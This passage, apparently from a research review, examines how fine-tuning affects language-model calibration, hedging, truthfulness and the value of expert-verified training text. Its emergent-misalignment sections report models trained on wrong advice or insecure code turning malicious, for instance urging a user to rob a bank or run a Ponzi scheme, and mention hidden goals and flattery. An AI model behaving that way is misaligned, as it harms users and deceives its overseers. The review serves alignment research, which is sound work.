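$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(f_i - o_i)^2$$

Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and 70 of them are right. Its ECE is 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20. Each right answer has a squared error of 0.01 and each wrong one has 0.81, so the Brier score, the mean over all 100 answers, is 0.25. If the model had given every answer at 70% confidence, its ECE would be 0 and its Brier score 0.21.

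That second model would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores wouldn't help anyone decide which answers to check. A more useful model might give 60 answers at 90% confidence, with 54 right, and 40 answers at 40% confidence, with 16 right. Its ECE is also 0, but its Brier score is 0.15. Researchers often also report AUROC (or AUC), the chance that a random right answer had higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 for the model whose confidence is always 70% and 0.79 for the more useful one.

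### Probabilities, stated numbers and hedges

The confidence in these formulas can come from the model's word probabilities, a number it states when asked, or the hedges in its prose. These measures often differ. A model might give "1931" a probability of 35%, reply "90%" when asked how sure it is, and write "The Marrowby bridge opened in 1931" with no hedge.

Word probabilities are easiest to interpret in multiple-choice tests, where one letter is the whole answer. In free text, they reflect uncertainty about both the fact and how to phrase it. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by sampling 50 answers to each question, grouping them by meaning and using the share in the largest group as the confidence. Chatbot users normally see only the chatbot's prose and any confidence figure they ask for.

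### Base models and finished models

In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested six models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 disciplines. They compared each base model with its instruction-tuned version, which includes all of the developer's later training. They tested the tuned versions both with a plain prompt and in the chat format, which separates the user's turns from the assistant's. The table gives averages over the six models. Confidence is calculated from the probabilities of the answer letters.

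| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 68.1% | 0.062 | 0.153 |
| Tuned, plain prompt | 71.8% | 0.193 | 0.217 |
| Tuned, chat format | 72.9% | 0.220 | 0.232 |

Fine-tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points, but it also raised expected calibration error (ECE), the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, by 13.1 points. The chat format raised accuracy by another 1.1 points and ECE by another 2.7. The effect on ECE varied widely between models. ECE rose from 0.057 to 0.080 in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, but from 0.062 to 0.384 in the smallest Gemma 3.

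The tuned models were also more confident in an answer when it appeared to be their own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues put the same answer in the assistant's turn or the user's turn, then asked the model how likely it was to be right. Average confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points higher for answers in the assistant's turn, depending on how the researchers asked. A developer can therefore get better-calibrated estimates by presenting the model's answer as the user's suggestion.

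Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, compared base and tuned versions of three smaller models on three multiple-choice tests. They also asked each model to state the probability that its chosen answer was right. Tuning increased the ECE of the word probabilities in all nine combinations of model and test. It also raised stated confidence in all nine, but lowered the ECE of that confidence in six.

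| Model | | ARC-Easy | MMLU | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | Accuracy | 82.2% | 64.1% | 70.8% |
| | Stated confidence | 49.2% | 48.2% | 46.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tuned | Accuracy | 82.2% | 68.4% | 75.9% |
| | Stated confidence | 90.4% | 91.8% | 91.1% |
| Mistral 7B, tuned | Accuracy | 83.4% | 59.7% | 69.2% |
| | Stated confidence | 93.8% | 91.5% | 92.2% |

The base Llama model's average stated confidence was a little under 50% on every test, and the tuned model's was a little over 90%. On ARC-Easy, where most answers were right, the higher confidence was closer to the model's accuracy, and ECE fell from 0.330 to 0.085. On MMLU it was too high, and ECE rose from 0.166 to 0.237. Confidence may have varied more between individual questions than these averages show, but it plainly didn't follow the difficulty of the tests. The tuned Qwen model was instead underconfident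 on CommonsenseQA, where it answered 82.5% of the questions correctly but its average stated confidence was only 39%.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, by contrast, found that tuning made stated confidence worse in every model. They asked about all four options for each question, three of them wrong, so a model that was confident in every option scored badly. Proskurina and colleagues asked only about the option the model had chosen.

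### How much of this comes from SFT

Finished models have usually been through preference training (DPO) or reinforcement learning (RL) as well as SFT. Some open models have public checkpoints for each stage. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested four checkpoints of Tülu 3 8B on 22,267 factual questions and counted the near-certain answers, those with a typical probability per word of at least 95%. *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured ECE on trivia questions for three checkpoints of Olmo 2 7B.

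| | Base | After SFT | After DPO | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3: near-certain and right | 6.5% | 13.3% | 21.3% | 24.6% |
| Tülu 3: near-certain and wrong | 0.3% | 1.2% | 2.8% | 3.8% |
| Tülu 3: share of near-certain answers that were wrong | 4% | 8% | 12% | 13% |
| Olmo 2: ECE, word probabilities | – | 0.163 | 0.196 | 0.212 |
| Olmo 2: ECE, stated confidence | – | 0.300 | 0.227 | 0.205 |

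When the Tülu base model was at least 95% certain, it was wrong about 4% of the time, roughly as expected at that level of confidence. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) doubled that error rate, and the later training stages raised it further. Huang and colleagues give conflicting accuracy figures for some of their other models, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its exact size. In Olmo 2, as in the comparison by Proskurina and colleagues, the confidence levels the model stated as numbers became better calibrated, while the probabilities it assigned to words became less so.

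Nakkiran and colleagues found that SFT did less damage to calibration. They compared three versions of Mistral 7B, measuring confidence by how much sampled answers agreed. The version with only SFT was closer to the base model in calibration, while the version that also had preference training was badly miscalibrated.

They attribute this to the training loss. Suppose a model is right only 60% of the time when it is 70% confident in an answer. It could lower its loss by moving some probability away from that answer, and training should find such a simple improvement. SFT uses the same loss as pre-training, so it keeps this pressure toward calibration. Preference training and ordinary RL optimise other quantities, although developers can add a reward for calibration, as in *CALIBER* (2026). The tests that developers train toward don't encourage calibration either, because most give "I don't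 know" the same zero as a wrong answer, as *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out.

The theory applies only to questions like those in the training data, and only when the model can predict its own answer before it starts to write, which reasoning models often can't do. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) found that RL gave reasoning models poor confidence estimates before the reasoning began but the most useful ones once it was complete.

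Outside these limits, fine-tuning can make a model more confident on an unfamiliar task without making it more accurate. Lithgow-Serrano, Kanjirangat and Antonucci (2025), in *Causal Understanding by LLMs*, asked models to sort sentences from medical abstracts into four types of causal claim. The base model Pythia scored about 25%, no better than chance. Dolly, which is Pythia after instruction tuning on examples written by Databricks employees, did no better. But expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.13 to 0.36 in the 7-billion-parameter version and from 0.15 to 0.56 in the 12-billion-parameter version.

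SFT can greatly improve calibration when the training data does match the test. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) further trained copies of Qwen3 4B on identical data using three methods.

| Further training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| SFT | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| RL | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

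However, the SFT data came from the same seven tasks as the test. Unlike a set of expert answers, it also included examples in which the model judged whether its own answers were right. SFT had therefore trained the model on the same judgement that the researchers used to measure its confidence on some of the tasks.

### A cost of familiar facts

Limiting training answers to what the model already knows reduced false claims in Becker and colleagues' experiments, but it may make calibration worse. Wang, Shi and colleagues (*Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, 2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on multiple-choice questions, using six mixtures of known and unknown facts. The more known facts a mixture contained, the more overconfident the model became. With only known facts, its accuracy levelled off after about 200 training steps, but its confidence kept rising until it averaged over 85% for both right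 and wrong answers.

Fine-tuning lowers the loss by making the model more confident in correct answers, even those it would have given anyway. Raising the probability of a correct target from 80% to 99% cuts its loss from 0.22 to 0.01. The model soon becomes this confident about facts it already knows, but takes longer to learn unknown ones, so accuracy and confidence rise together.

Wang and colleagues started from instruction-tuned models and measured probabilities rather than false claims in prose. A filtered dataset could therefore reduce errors in biographies and still make the model too sure of its answers in a quiz. Deleting known facts isn't a dependable remedy, since removing a quarter of them improved calibration on one dataset and worsened it on another. Keeping them and penalizing overconfidence only on known examples worked better, cutting expected calibration error (ECE) in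 Llama 3 8B by an average of 57%.

### Whose uncertainty the text records

When an expert writes that a bridge "probably" opened in 1931, "probably" reflects the expert's evidence, not the model's. As Gao argued, a model that imitates such text also imitates the writer's confidence.

Suppose experts answer many questions about the dates of bridges, finding each date in council minutes. They are certain every time, so they never hedge. A model fine-tuned on their answers is then asked about 100 new bridges and has a 40% chance of being right about each. It answers without hedging, as the experts did, and gets 60 wrong. If a reader takes a flat statement as 100% confidence, the ECE and the Brier score are both 0.60. If each answer had instead included a stated confidence of 40%, the ECE would be 0 and the Brier score 0.24, with the same 60 mistakes.

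Every training answer in this example was true, and no expert was overconfident. Better fact-checking would make the problem worse if it made the experts more certain.

The expert can also know less than the model. An expert who has found only one newspaper report might write that another bridge "probably" opened in 1908, even though the model has learned the date from many sources and gets it right 95% of the time. Training on that sentence then teaches the model to hedge about a date it knows.

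Some hedges, such as "Engineers disagree about why the bridge collapsed", describe the state of the evidence. Their truth doesn't depend on who writes them, so an expert can check them like any other claim, and the model can learn them as facts. Experts' caution may be most valuable in these sentences. But "probably" can express either uncertainty in the evidence or the writer's own doubt, and the training loss treats both the same way.

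Nobody seems to have trained a model on experts' hedges and measured the result. The closest evidence is *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (2026), which traces a model's stated confidence back to the training examples that influenced it most. For each answer, it compares the influence of examples about the same content with that of examples containing similar expressions of confidence. The examples with similar expressions sometimes had more influence, which suggests that models partly imitate the language of certainty without basing it on what they have learned about the subject.

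### Targets built from the model's own accuracy

SFT can teach a model to express its own uncertainty if the developer measures that uncertainty first. Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans showed this in 2022 by fine-tuning GPT-3 to state its confidence in its answers to arithmetic problems, using its measured accuracy on each type of problem as the target. Later methods extended the idea to other kinds of text. R-Tuning compares the model's answers with the correct ones and adds a statement to each training example that the model is sure or unsure. For long answers, linguistic calibration samples several answers from the model and combines them into one text whose hedges reflect how often each claim appeared. It then uses RL to reward texts from which a reader can make well-calibrated forecasts.

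Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, tested how far such training carries over to new subjects. They asked GPT-4.1 mini each training question ten times and recorded its most common answer and how often it gave that answer. They then checked how often answers given that frequently were right. If the model said "1931" eight times out of ten, but only half of the answers it gave that often were right, the training target would be "1931" with a confidence of about 0.5.

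They trained the model on academic multiple-choice questions (MMLU-Pro), school maths (GSM8K) and trivia (TriviaQA). They tested it on new questions from these sets and from three others, which cover popular misconceptions, medicine and law.

| Test | In training? | ECE, before → after | AUC, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Yes | 0.61 → 0.04 | 0.52 → 0.67 |
| GSM8K | Yes | 0.75 → 0.06 | 0.53 → 0.77 |
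| TriviaQA | Yes | 0.42 → 0.08 | 0.75 → 0.86 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | No | 0.10 → 0.18 | 0.67 → 0.73 |
| MetaMedQA (medicine) | No | 0.23 → 0.18 | 0.71 → 0.75 |
| LegalBench (law) | No | 0.33 → 0.20 | 0.58 → 0.63 |

Accuracy hardly changed, as expected, because the model was trained on its own answers, including its mistakes. The gains were large in the subjects used for training and much smaller elsewhere. On TruthfulQA, the model got better at giving right answers more confidence than wrong ones, but its confidence scores matched its actual accuracy less closely. Results for Llama 3.1 70B were broadly similar.

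Training the model to state its confidence as a number also did not make it better at choosing which of two questions it was more likely to answer correctly, or vice versa. Training on both tasks together lowered ECE to 0.15 in medicine and law and 0.13 on TruthfulQA, which was still worse than before any training.

The correct answers were essential even though the model never learned to reproduce them. When Steyvers and colleagues used the raw agreement between samples as the target, ECE in the subjects used for training was between 0.23 and 0.40, instead of 0.04 to 0.08. The model often gives the same wrong answer across samples. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) found the same in a small test of 100 trivia questions. One model repeated four of its nine errors in every extra sample, and another repeated two of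 its eight.

Raw agreement among a model's answers is still useful if the aim is honesty. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025) adds hedges to a model's own answers according to how much they vary, then fine-tunes the model on the result. A model trained this way uses "probably" when its answers vary, which accurately describes its state. It will still state a misconception without a hedge if it always gives the same wrong answer.

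These methods suggest a different use for expert-verified text. A developer can use its facts as an answer key to measure how often the model is right at a given level of agreement, instead of having the model copy the experts' sentences. The developer can then base the model's confidence on that measured accuracy.

### When a hedge is worth something

A hedge is informative if the model is wrong more often when it hedges than when it doesn't. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, gets 40 right and writes "probably" in 20 of them. If 8 of those 20 are right and 32 of the other 80, accuracy is 40% in both groups and the hedge is uninformative. If only 2 of the 20 are right and 38 of the other 80, accuracy is 10% with the hedge and 47.5% without it, so the hedge is a useful warning. Even then, more than half of the unhedged answers are wrong, so the absence of a hedge doesn't make an answer reliable.

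Experts' hedges could pass this test to some extent without anyone measuring the model, because obscure subjects tend to be hard for both the expert and the model. The hedges would do worst where the expert has records the model never learned from, and access to such records is often the reason for hiring the expert.

Tuned models do seem to have the information needed to hedge better. Tan and colleagues had the base version of Olmo 2 score the finished model's answers to trivia questions. Using the base model's probabilities as confidence scores reduced ECE from 0.212 to 0.027. A linear adjustment to the finished model's internal state reduced it to 0.031. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found internal patterns in base models that correspond to confidence, and used them to raise or lower the confidence that the tuned versions stated. Some of the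 overconfidence therefore arises because a tuned model's stated confidence doesn't reflect information the model still has.

A model's stated confidence can be very informative on short questions. In the test by Meyer and colleagues, a right answer had higher stated confidence than a wrong one about 95% of the time. But rewording the request without changing its meaning moved the stated confidence of 4% to 9% of answers across an 80% threshold. Biographies are closer than trivia to what experts write, and in a sample of 100 claims from biographies, true claims received only modestly higher confidence than false ones.

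Words of certainty are an even weaker guide to whether an answer is correct. *Navigating the Grey Area* (2023) found that models answered trivia questions less accurately when expressions of high certainty were added to the questions than when expressions of low certainty were. We would expect the opposite if confident wording reliably accompanied correct answers in the models' training text.

A developer who pays for expert text could therefore keep the hedges that describe the evidence, and replace those that express the expert's own doubt with statements of the model's measured confidence. Sentences without hedges would also need such statements wherever the model is often wrong.

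## Whether truthfulness learned from examples carries over to new subjects

Training a model to state its confidence helped much less on new subjects than on the subjects used for training. Truthfulness itself may carry over better. The strongest argument that verified text teaches more than style is that a model has already learned from pre-training how reliable writers differ from unreliable ones. Fine-tuning on true answers would then only have to make the model write like a reliable writer, and the model might do so even on subjects the experts never covered.

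### The persona hypothesis

Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) argue in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* that a model can group truthful sources into what they call a persona. They reason that pre-training text comes from many sources, including public health agencies and conspiracy websites, and that a model predicts the next word better if it can infer what kind of source the text comes from. Sources that are right about vaccines tend to be right about other things too, and the model can group them by the features they share, such as a formal tone and agreement on certain facts.

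On this view, a model's answer is a mixture of what different kinds of writer would say. If *k* stands for a kind of writer,

$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{question}) = \sum_k P(\text{answer} \mid k, \text{question})\; P(k \mid \text{question})$$

Suppose reliable writers would answer a question about a popular myth correctly 90% of the time, and unreliable writers 20% of the time. A model that gives the reliable writers a weight of 40% will answer correctly 48% of the time. If fine-tuning raises that weight to 90%, the model will answer correctly 83% of the time, although it has learned nothing new about the myth. The same shift in weight would improve its answers about other myths.

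Truthfulness learned from examples can carry over to a new subject only where the model has the right answer to choose. Joshi and colleagues apply the hypothesis only to falsehoods that appear in pre-training text, not to those a model invents, such as a false date for the Marrowby bridge.

### True answers about unrelated subjects

To test the idea, Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned Alpaca, an early instruction-following model, on about 650 questions from TruthfulQA, the set that invites popular misconceptions, and tested it on the other 164. The questions are factually unrelated, so learning that blood type has no influence on personality, for example, doesn't help with a question about weather and climate. They trained other copies on false answers to the same questions, and on equal numbers of ordinary questions from two other datasets, TriviaQA and MS MARCO. The table gives the share of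 truthful answers.

| Fine-tuning data | TruthfulQA, automatic judge | TruthfulQA, human judges | BigBench misconceptions, human judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0% | 31.7% | 54.2% |
| True answers | 74.4% | 58.0% | 59.4% |
| False answers | 9.8% | 6.7% | 30.7% |
| TriviaQA | 24.4% | 15.2% | 45.3% |
| MS MARCO | 37.8% | 21.3% | 49.2% |

The gain on TruthfulQA was large, and it remained when Joshi and colleagues removed whole categories of questions from training, such as those on law, health and other specialist fields. Training on a fifth of the dataset worked as well as training on four fifths, as we would expect if training brings out something the model already has.

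But the gain may partly come from models learning to contradict the questioner, since many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption and "no" is often the right answer. Joshi and colleagues added the BigBench questions to check for this. There, true answers raised the score by only 5 points, well within the margin of error of about 10, even though there was plenty of room to improve. False answers lowered it by more than 23 points, so only untruthfulness clearly carried over.

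The TriviaQA result is more worrying for anyone buying verified text, because the model became less truthful even though these answers were also true. Joshi and colleagues explain that trivia questions have no common false answers, so training on them doesn't push the model towards either reliable or unreliable writers. That would explain no change in truthfulness better than a fall. The model may also have learned always to reply with a name. Or, since training ran for 30 passes, it may have been harmed by learning facts it didn't know, an effect Gekhman and colleagues found. If the persona hypothesis is right, the most useful verified answers are to questions that unreliable writers often get wrong.

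### When reliability is limited to one field

Joshi and colleagues then created a set of equations by simulated "writers" and controlled which writers were truthful. The equations used invented operators, each with a true meaning and a false one. If an operator's true meaning was addition, a truthful writer would give 5 for the numbers 3 and 2, while an untruthful one might subtract and give 1. The researchers trained a small model from scratch on these equations, each labelled with its writer.

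In one version, two writers were truthful on all four operators and a third was untruthful on all of them. The model also saw new writers use three of the operators. When asked about the fourth, it predicted true answers for new writers who had been truthful on the other three and false answers for those who had been untruthful.

In another version, each of the three original writers was truthful on only two operators, with little overlap. The model still saw true answers for every operator, but it no longer extended a truthful writer's habits to the fourth operator. It gave false answers for the most truthful of the new writers. This setup closely resembles a world in which every expert is reliable only within a speciality. Truthfulness can spread from verified medical answers to answers about law only if the pre-training text has already linked reliable doctors with reliable lawyers.

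The experiment also supports the idea that fine-tuning changes which answer a model picks. Joshi and colleagues could recover both the true and the false answer before the model gave either, with a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal state. When the writer was untruthful, the probe recovered the true answer 93% of the time, compared with 48% for the answer to an unrelated operation.

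### How wrong advice spreads

Training on bad answers provides more striking evidence that narrow training has broad effects. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it gave malicious replies to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) extended the experiment in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and had GPT-4o write a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one to each. The model became broadly misaligned after training on any set of wrong answers, but not after training on correct ones. After training on wrong advice about cars, it suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank and start a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong answers,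 which contained more technical detail, caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones.

To find out why, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features. One feature that became more active after the bad training normally responds to quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it in the original model made that model misaligned, and weakening it in the misaligned models made them behave better. Other influential features corresponded to sarcasm and satirical advice. Wang and colleagues suggest that pre-training teaches a model many characters, and that training on wrong answers strengthens the characters most likely to give such answers.

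Later work supports this. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four open models and linked them to pre-training documents about villains, domination and harmful agency. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) extracted the relevant internal directions before any harmful fine-tuning, so they can't simply be a by-product of it.

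Misalignment in these tests means malice or support for illegal and unethical acts, not factual errors. The feature for dubious characters increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, while a sarcasm feature did increase factual errors. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) provides more direct evidence on honesty. Llama 3.3 70B's score on the MASK honesty benchmark fell from 56.3% to 46.2% after it was trained on risky financial advice.

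Whether a model becomes misaligned depends partly on how much of its training text is wrong and how long it trains. Wang and colleagues mixed right and wrong answers in different proportions and found misalignment when a quarter of the health answers were wrong, but only when three quarters of the code was insecure. The feature for dubious characters became more active with 5% wrong text. Expert checking should normally keep errors well below a quarter, and occasional honest mistakes may have a different effect from answers written to be wrong. In one example from *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), a model trained on insecure code had learned the task after 8 steps without becoming misaligned, but was misaligned after 40.

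### Whether correct text improves a sound model

Correct answers can repair the damage quickly. Wang and colleagues trained the insecure-code model on secure code for 35 steps, after which only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Correct health advice, though unrelated to code, worked almost as well, leaving 0.5% misaligned. But the model trained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code, so correct text from another field had stopped the problem from spreading to other subjects without fully removing it from code.

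This doesn't show that good text improves a model that was already sound. GPT-4o scored close to zero for misalignment before training, so correct advice could hardly have lowered its score, and the researchers didn't test whether its answers about history or chemistry became more accurate.

The clearest positive result also comes from a model that started out unsafe. Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, began with a version of Mistral 7B that gave unsafe answers to over 90% of harmful requests. They trained copies on 500 ordinary helpful answers and 500 safe replies, all about either harassment or illegal acts. Even for the least successful copy, the rate of harmful answers on a general safety test fell by about 56 percentage points. The improvement extended to categories that the researchers had removed from the training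 data, including requests to spread misinformation. But refusing to write propaganda doesn't require knowledge of obscure facts, so a model that refuses can still get dates wrong.

Training on good text doesn't seem to protect a model against later training on bad text either. In *Alignment Pretraining*, the models trained on favourable stories about AI behaved better at first, but they became misaligned like the other models after training on bad medical, financial or sports advice.

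In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models to show a trait in one domain, then compared how often it appeared there and in other domains. After a probit transformation, which stretches out differences near 0% and 100%, the two rates often had a linear relationship. A developer could use such a relationship to estimate how much of the experts' manner will appear in other domains. But detecting a trait doesn't establish whether the facts are right, so truthfulness would need to be measured separately.

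Honesty training may not carry over to invented facts. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trained models to take on an honest persona that reports problems in their own answers. The persona recognised most types of misbehaviour it had not been trained on, such as flattery and hidden goals, but did very badly on fabricated statistics unless they were in its training data. The paper suggests that a model may fabricate a figure without representing it as false, in which case an honest persona would have nothing to report.

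### Truth or the style of truth

Reliable writers may be recognisable by style alone. If a model identifies them by their formal tone and citations, training on verified text will push it towards imitating everyone who writes that way, including people who are confidently wrong. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know which features their models used or whether those features were spurious.

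One reply is that a model can learn to distinguish truth from falsehood without any help from style. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, trained small models on pairs of simple facts. Usually both facts in a pair were true, and otherwise both were random, with no difference in wording. A model that can tell that the first fact is false knows not to expect a true one next. If a share ρ of the pairs is true and there are many possible answers, recognising this lowers the loss on the second answer by

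$$H(\rho) = -\rho \log_2 \rho - (1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho)$$

The uncertainty about whether a pair is true is 1 bit if half the pairs are true, 0.08 bits if 99% are, and zero if all of them are. The models memorised the facts within about 1,000 training steps and began to separate true pairs from false ones after about 7,500. They learned to do this even when 99.9% of the pairs were true, but not when all of them were, even after full training. In this setting, training on perfectly verified text doesn't reward a model for representing truth. A developer who fine-tunes only on true answers is relying on what the model learned earlier from text containing both true and false statements.

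Llama 3 8B, a full-sized model, behaves similarly. When Ravfogel and colleagues put two false sentences before a statement, the model assigned the correct ending a probability about 4.5 times lower than after two true sentences. Shifting the model's internal state in the direction that separates true statements from false ones raised the probability again.

Their evidence that falsehoods cluster in ordinary text is weaker. In a collection of news articles, pairs of events labelled "certainly false" occurred about twice as often as expected by chance. But that label usually means that the article says an event did not happen, so an accurate report that a minister did not resign would count towards the total.

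Probes of larger models give mixed results. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) tested 16 models and found that simple probes partly tracked truth and partly relied on spurious cues. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) found that true and false statements become harder to separate as they look less like pre-training text. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026), a probe for honesty had a nearly perfect AUROC on the original questions, but its AUROC was between 0.52 and 0.59, slightly better than chance, when the questions were reworded.

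*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.926 on paraphrased answers to new questions, but the paraphrases mostly added openings such as "To be precise". *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes more useful evidence from other researchers, who found that changing style alone reduced the performance of probes on a 27-billion-parameter model to chance. Probes trained on varied styles detected their target almost perfectly, so the information was still in the model and the first probes had learned to rely on style. A fine-tuned model could also learn to rely on style if every expert writes in the same formal voice. A developer might do better with checked answers in several voices, including plain and informal ones, though nobody seems to have tried this.

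### False answers in the same style as true ones

*Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to separating truthfulness from style. The researchers had models answer questions about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports. For mathematics and trivia, the instructions for right and wrong answers set the same style rules, including a ban on hedging. The researchers sorted the wrong answers into five levels, from small slips to nonsense, and trained copies of Qwen3.6 27B on each level.

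Models trained on correct answers did not become misaligned. In mathematics, models trained on the mildest errors gave misaligned replies to 4% of unrelated questions, and those trained on the worst errors did so for over 60%. The more strongly the original model had preferred the correct answer to the one it was trained on, the more misaligned it became. The correct answers also had an assured tone, so tone alone can't have caused the misalignment. However, the comparison wasn't perfectly matched, because the most absurd answers also differed from the correct ones in content.

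In a second experiment, Villegas-Suarez and colleagues taught models one false fact at a time about recent events. They generated some training answers by simply instructing a model to assert the falsehood, and others by describing a world in which it was true and had consequences. For 11 of the 12 facts, training on the answers from the described world led to less misalignment. A probe showed that this training also usually replaced the truth with the falsehood in the model's internal representations. Models were most misaligned when they stated the falsehood but still represented the truth internally.

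This raises a problem for verified text that corrects a model's mistakes because, as Villegas-Suarez and colleagues point out, a model can't distinguish a correction that contradicts what it has learned from a falsehood. Becker and colleagues' base model consistently put dark matter at 27% of matter, so the correct figure of 85% would contradict what it had learned, just as a false figure would. No one has tested whether true corrections do the same harm, and a few of them among thousands of familiar answers would probably do much less harm than a dataset devoted to one falsehood. But the experiment gives experts a reason to explain a correction as well as state it. Here, they could add that 27% is dark matter's share of all mass and energy, which reconciles the two figures.

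Training a model to talk like someone doesn't always change what it internally represents as true. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 300 answers in the voice of each of 15 characters from the past, including Darwin. They measured how the model internally represented claims that the character would have accepted but that are now known to be false, such as that an ether carries light. On a scale where 0 is the average false statement and 1 the average true one, fine-tuning moved these claims up by only 0.05. When challenged, the model defended them 14% of the time. Emergent misalignment moved false claims about historical atrocities up by 0.28.

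If training on experts' answers works like this role-play, it will mostly change what a model says. If the model has a fact wrong, it may learn to repeat the expert's answer but drop it when a user objects.

### Labels for checked text

A label can show a model which sentences were checked, even when checked and unchecked sentences look identical. Suppose half the sentences in a dataset are checked, and 98% of the checked sentences are right but only 70% of the unchecked ones are. A model that can't tell which are which should treat every sentence as 84% likely to be right. With labels, it could rely more on the checked sentences.

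Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested whether models learn to use such labels. They gave famous people random aliases and wrote definitions such as "xyz is Cleopatra", each marked with one of two meaningless tags. In the first stage of training, the model also saw questions and answers about the aliases. The answers always agreed with definitions that had the first tag and contradicted those that had the second. In the next stage, the model saw only definitions of new aliases, marked with the same two tags.

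When the researchers then asked about the new aliases, the model made more use of definitions with the reliable tag. Nothing in the second stage rewarded this, so the first stage must have changed how the model learned from new text. The difference was small and first became noticeable in models with a billion parameters. On direct questions about who an alias stood for, definitions with a completely new tag worked better than those with the reliable one, which remains unexplained.

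A trusted label can also make a model more likely to rely on mistakes. When the reliable tag was right 95% of the time, the model relied more on wrong definitions with that tag than on correct definitions with the unreliable one. An expert's rare errors might therefore be harder to correct than errors from a less trusted source.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, found a much larger effect in pre-training. They trained models on biographies of invented people. An eighth of the text was about people who each appeared 100 times, and the rest was about people who hardly ever reappeared. Adding the second group reduced the amount the model could store about the first by a factor of up to 20. Starting each text about the first group with a marker limited the reduction to a factor of two, and there was no reduction when the marker was used and each person appeared 300 times.

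Allen-Zhu and Li compare the marker to a web address such as wikipedia.org, but in their experiment it marked text that was repeated. All the people described were invented, so neither group's descriptions were truer than the other's. In Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiment, the reliable tag marked statements that agreed with other text. Agreement is closer to truth than repetition is, although they warn that conspiracy theories can also support one another. Neither experiment gave the model any way to check a claim against the world.

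*URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that adding each page's address to real web text let a model trained on 60 billion tokens match one trained on 100 billion without addresses. Adding scores for educational quality made no noticeable difference. A quality score may repeat what a model can already infer from the page, while an address links the page to others from the same source. If so, a label naming the expert or archive behind an answer could be more useful than the label "verified".

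In experiments with artificial languages, *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that models trained with labels were worse at working out a text's hidden properties from a short prompt without a label. Chatbot users often write short prompts and don't attach labels, but a developer can add one behind the scenes. The 2019 model CTRL, for example, used source names to steer what it wrote, according to *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025).

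Current models already respond to named sources in a prompt, but they often judge those sources poorly. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) presented conflicting facts in tables, to limit the influence of style, and found that models consistently preferred sources presumed to be more credible. According to the survey of earlier work in *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026), this preference reverses when a less credible source repeats its claim several times. The same survey describes a large test in which models were close to chance at judging a source's reliability and relied about twice as much on its popularity as on its reliability.

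None of these experiments labelled fine-tuning answers by whether an expert had checked them. A developer who tried this would also need to include some unchecked answers, because the model can't learn what the label means if every example has it.

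## What expert writers and expert raters contribute

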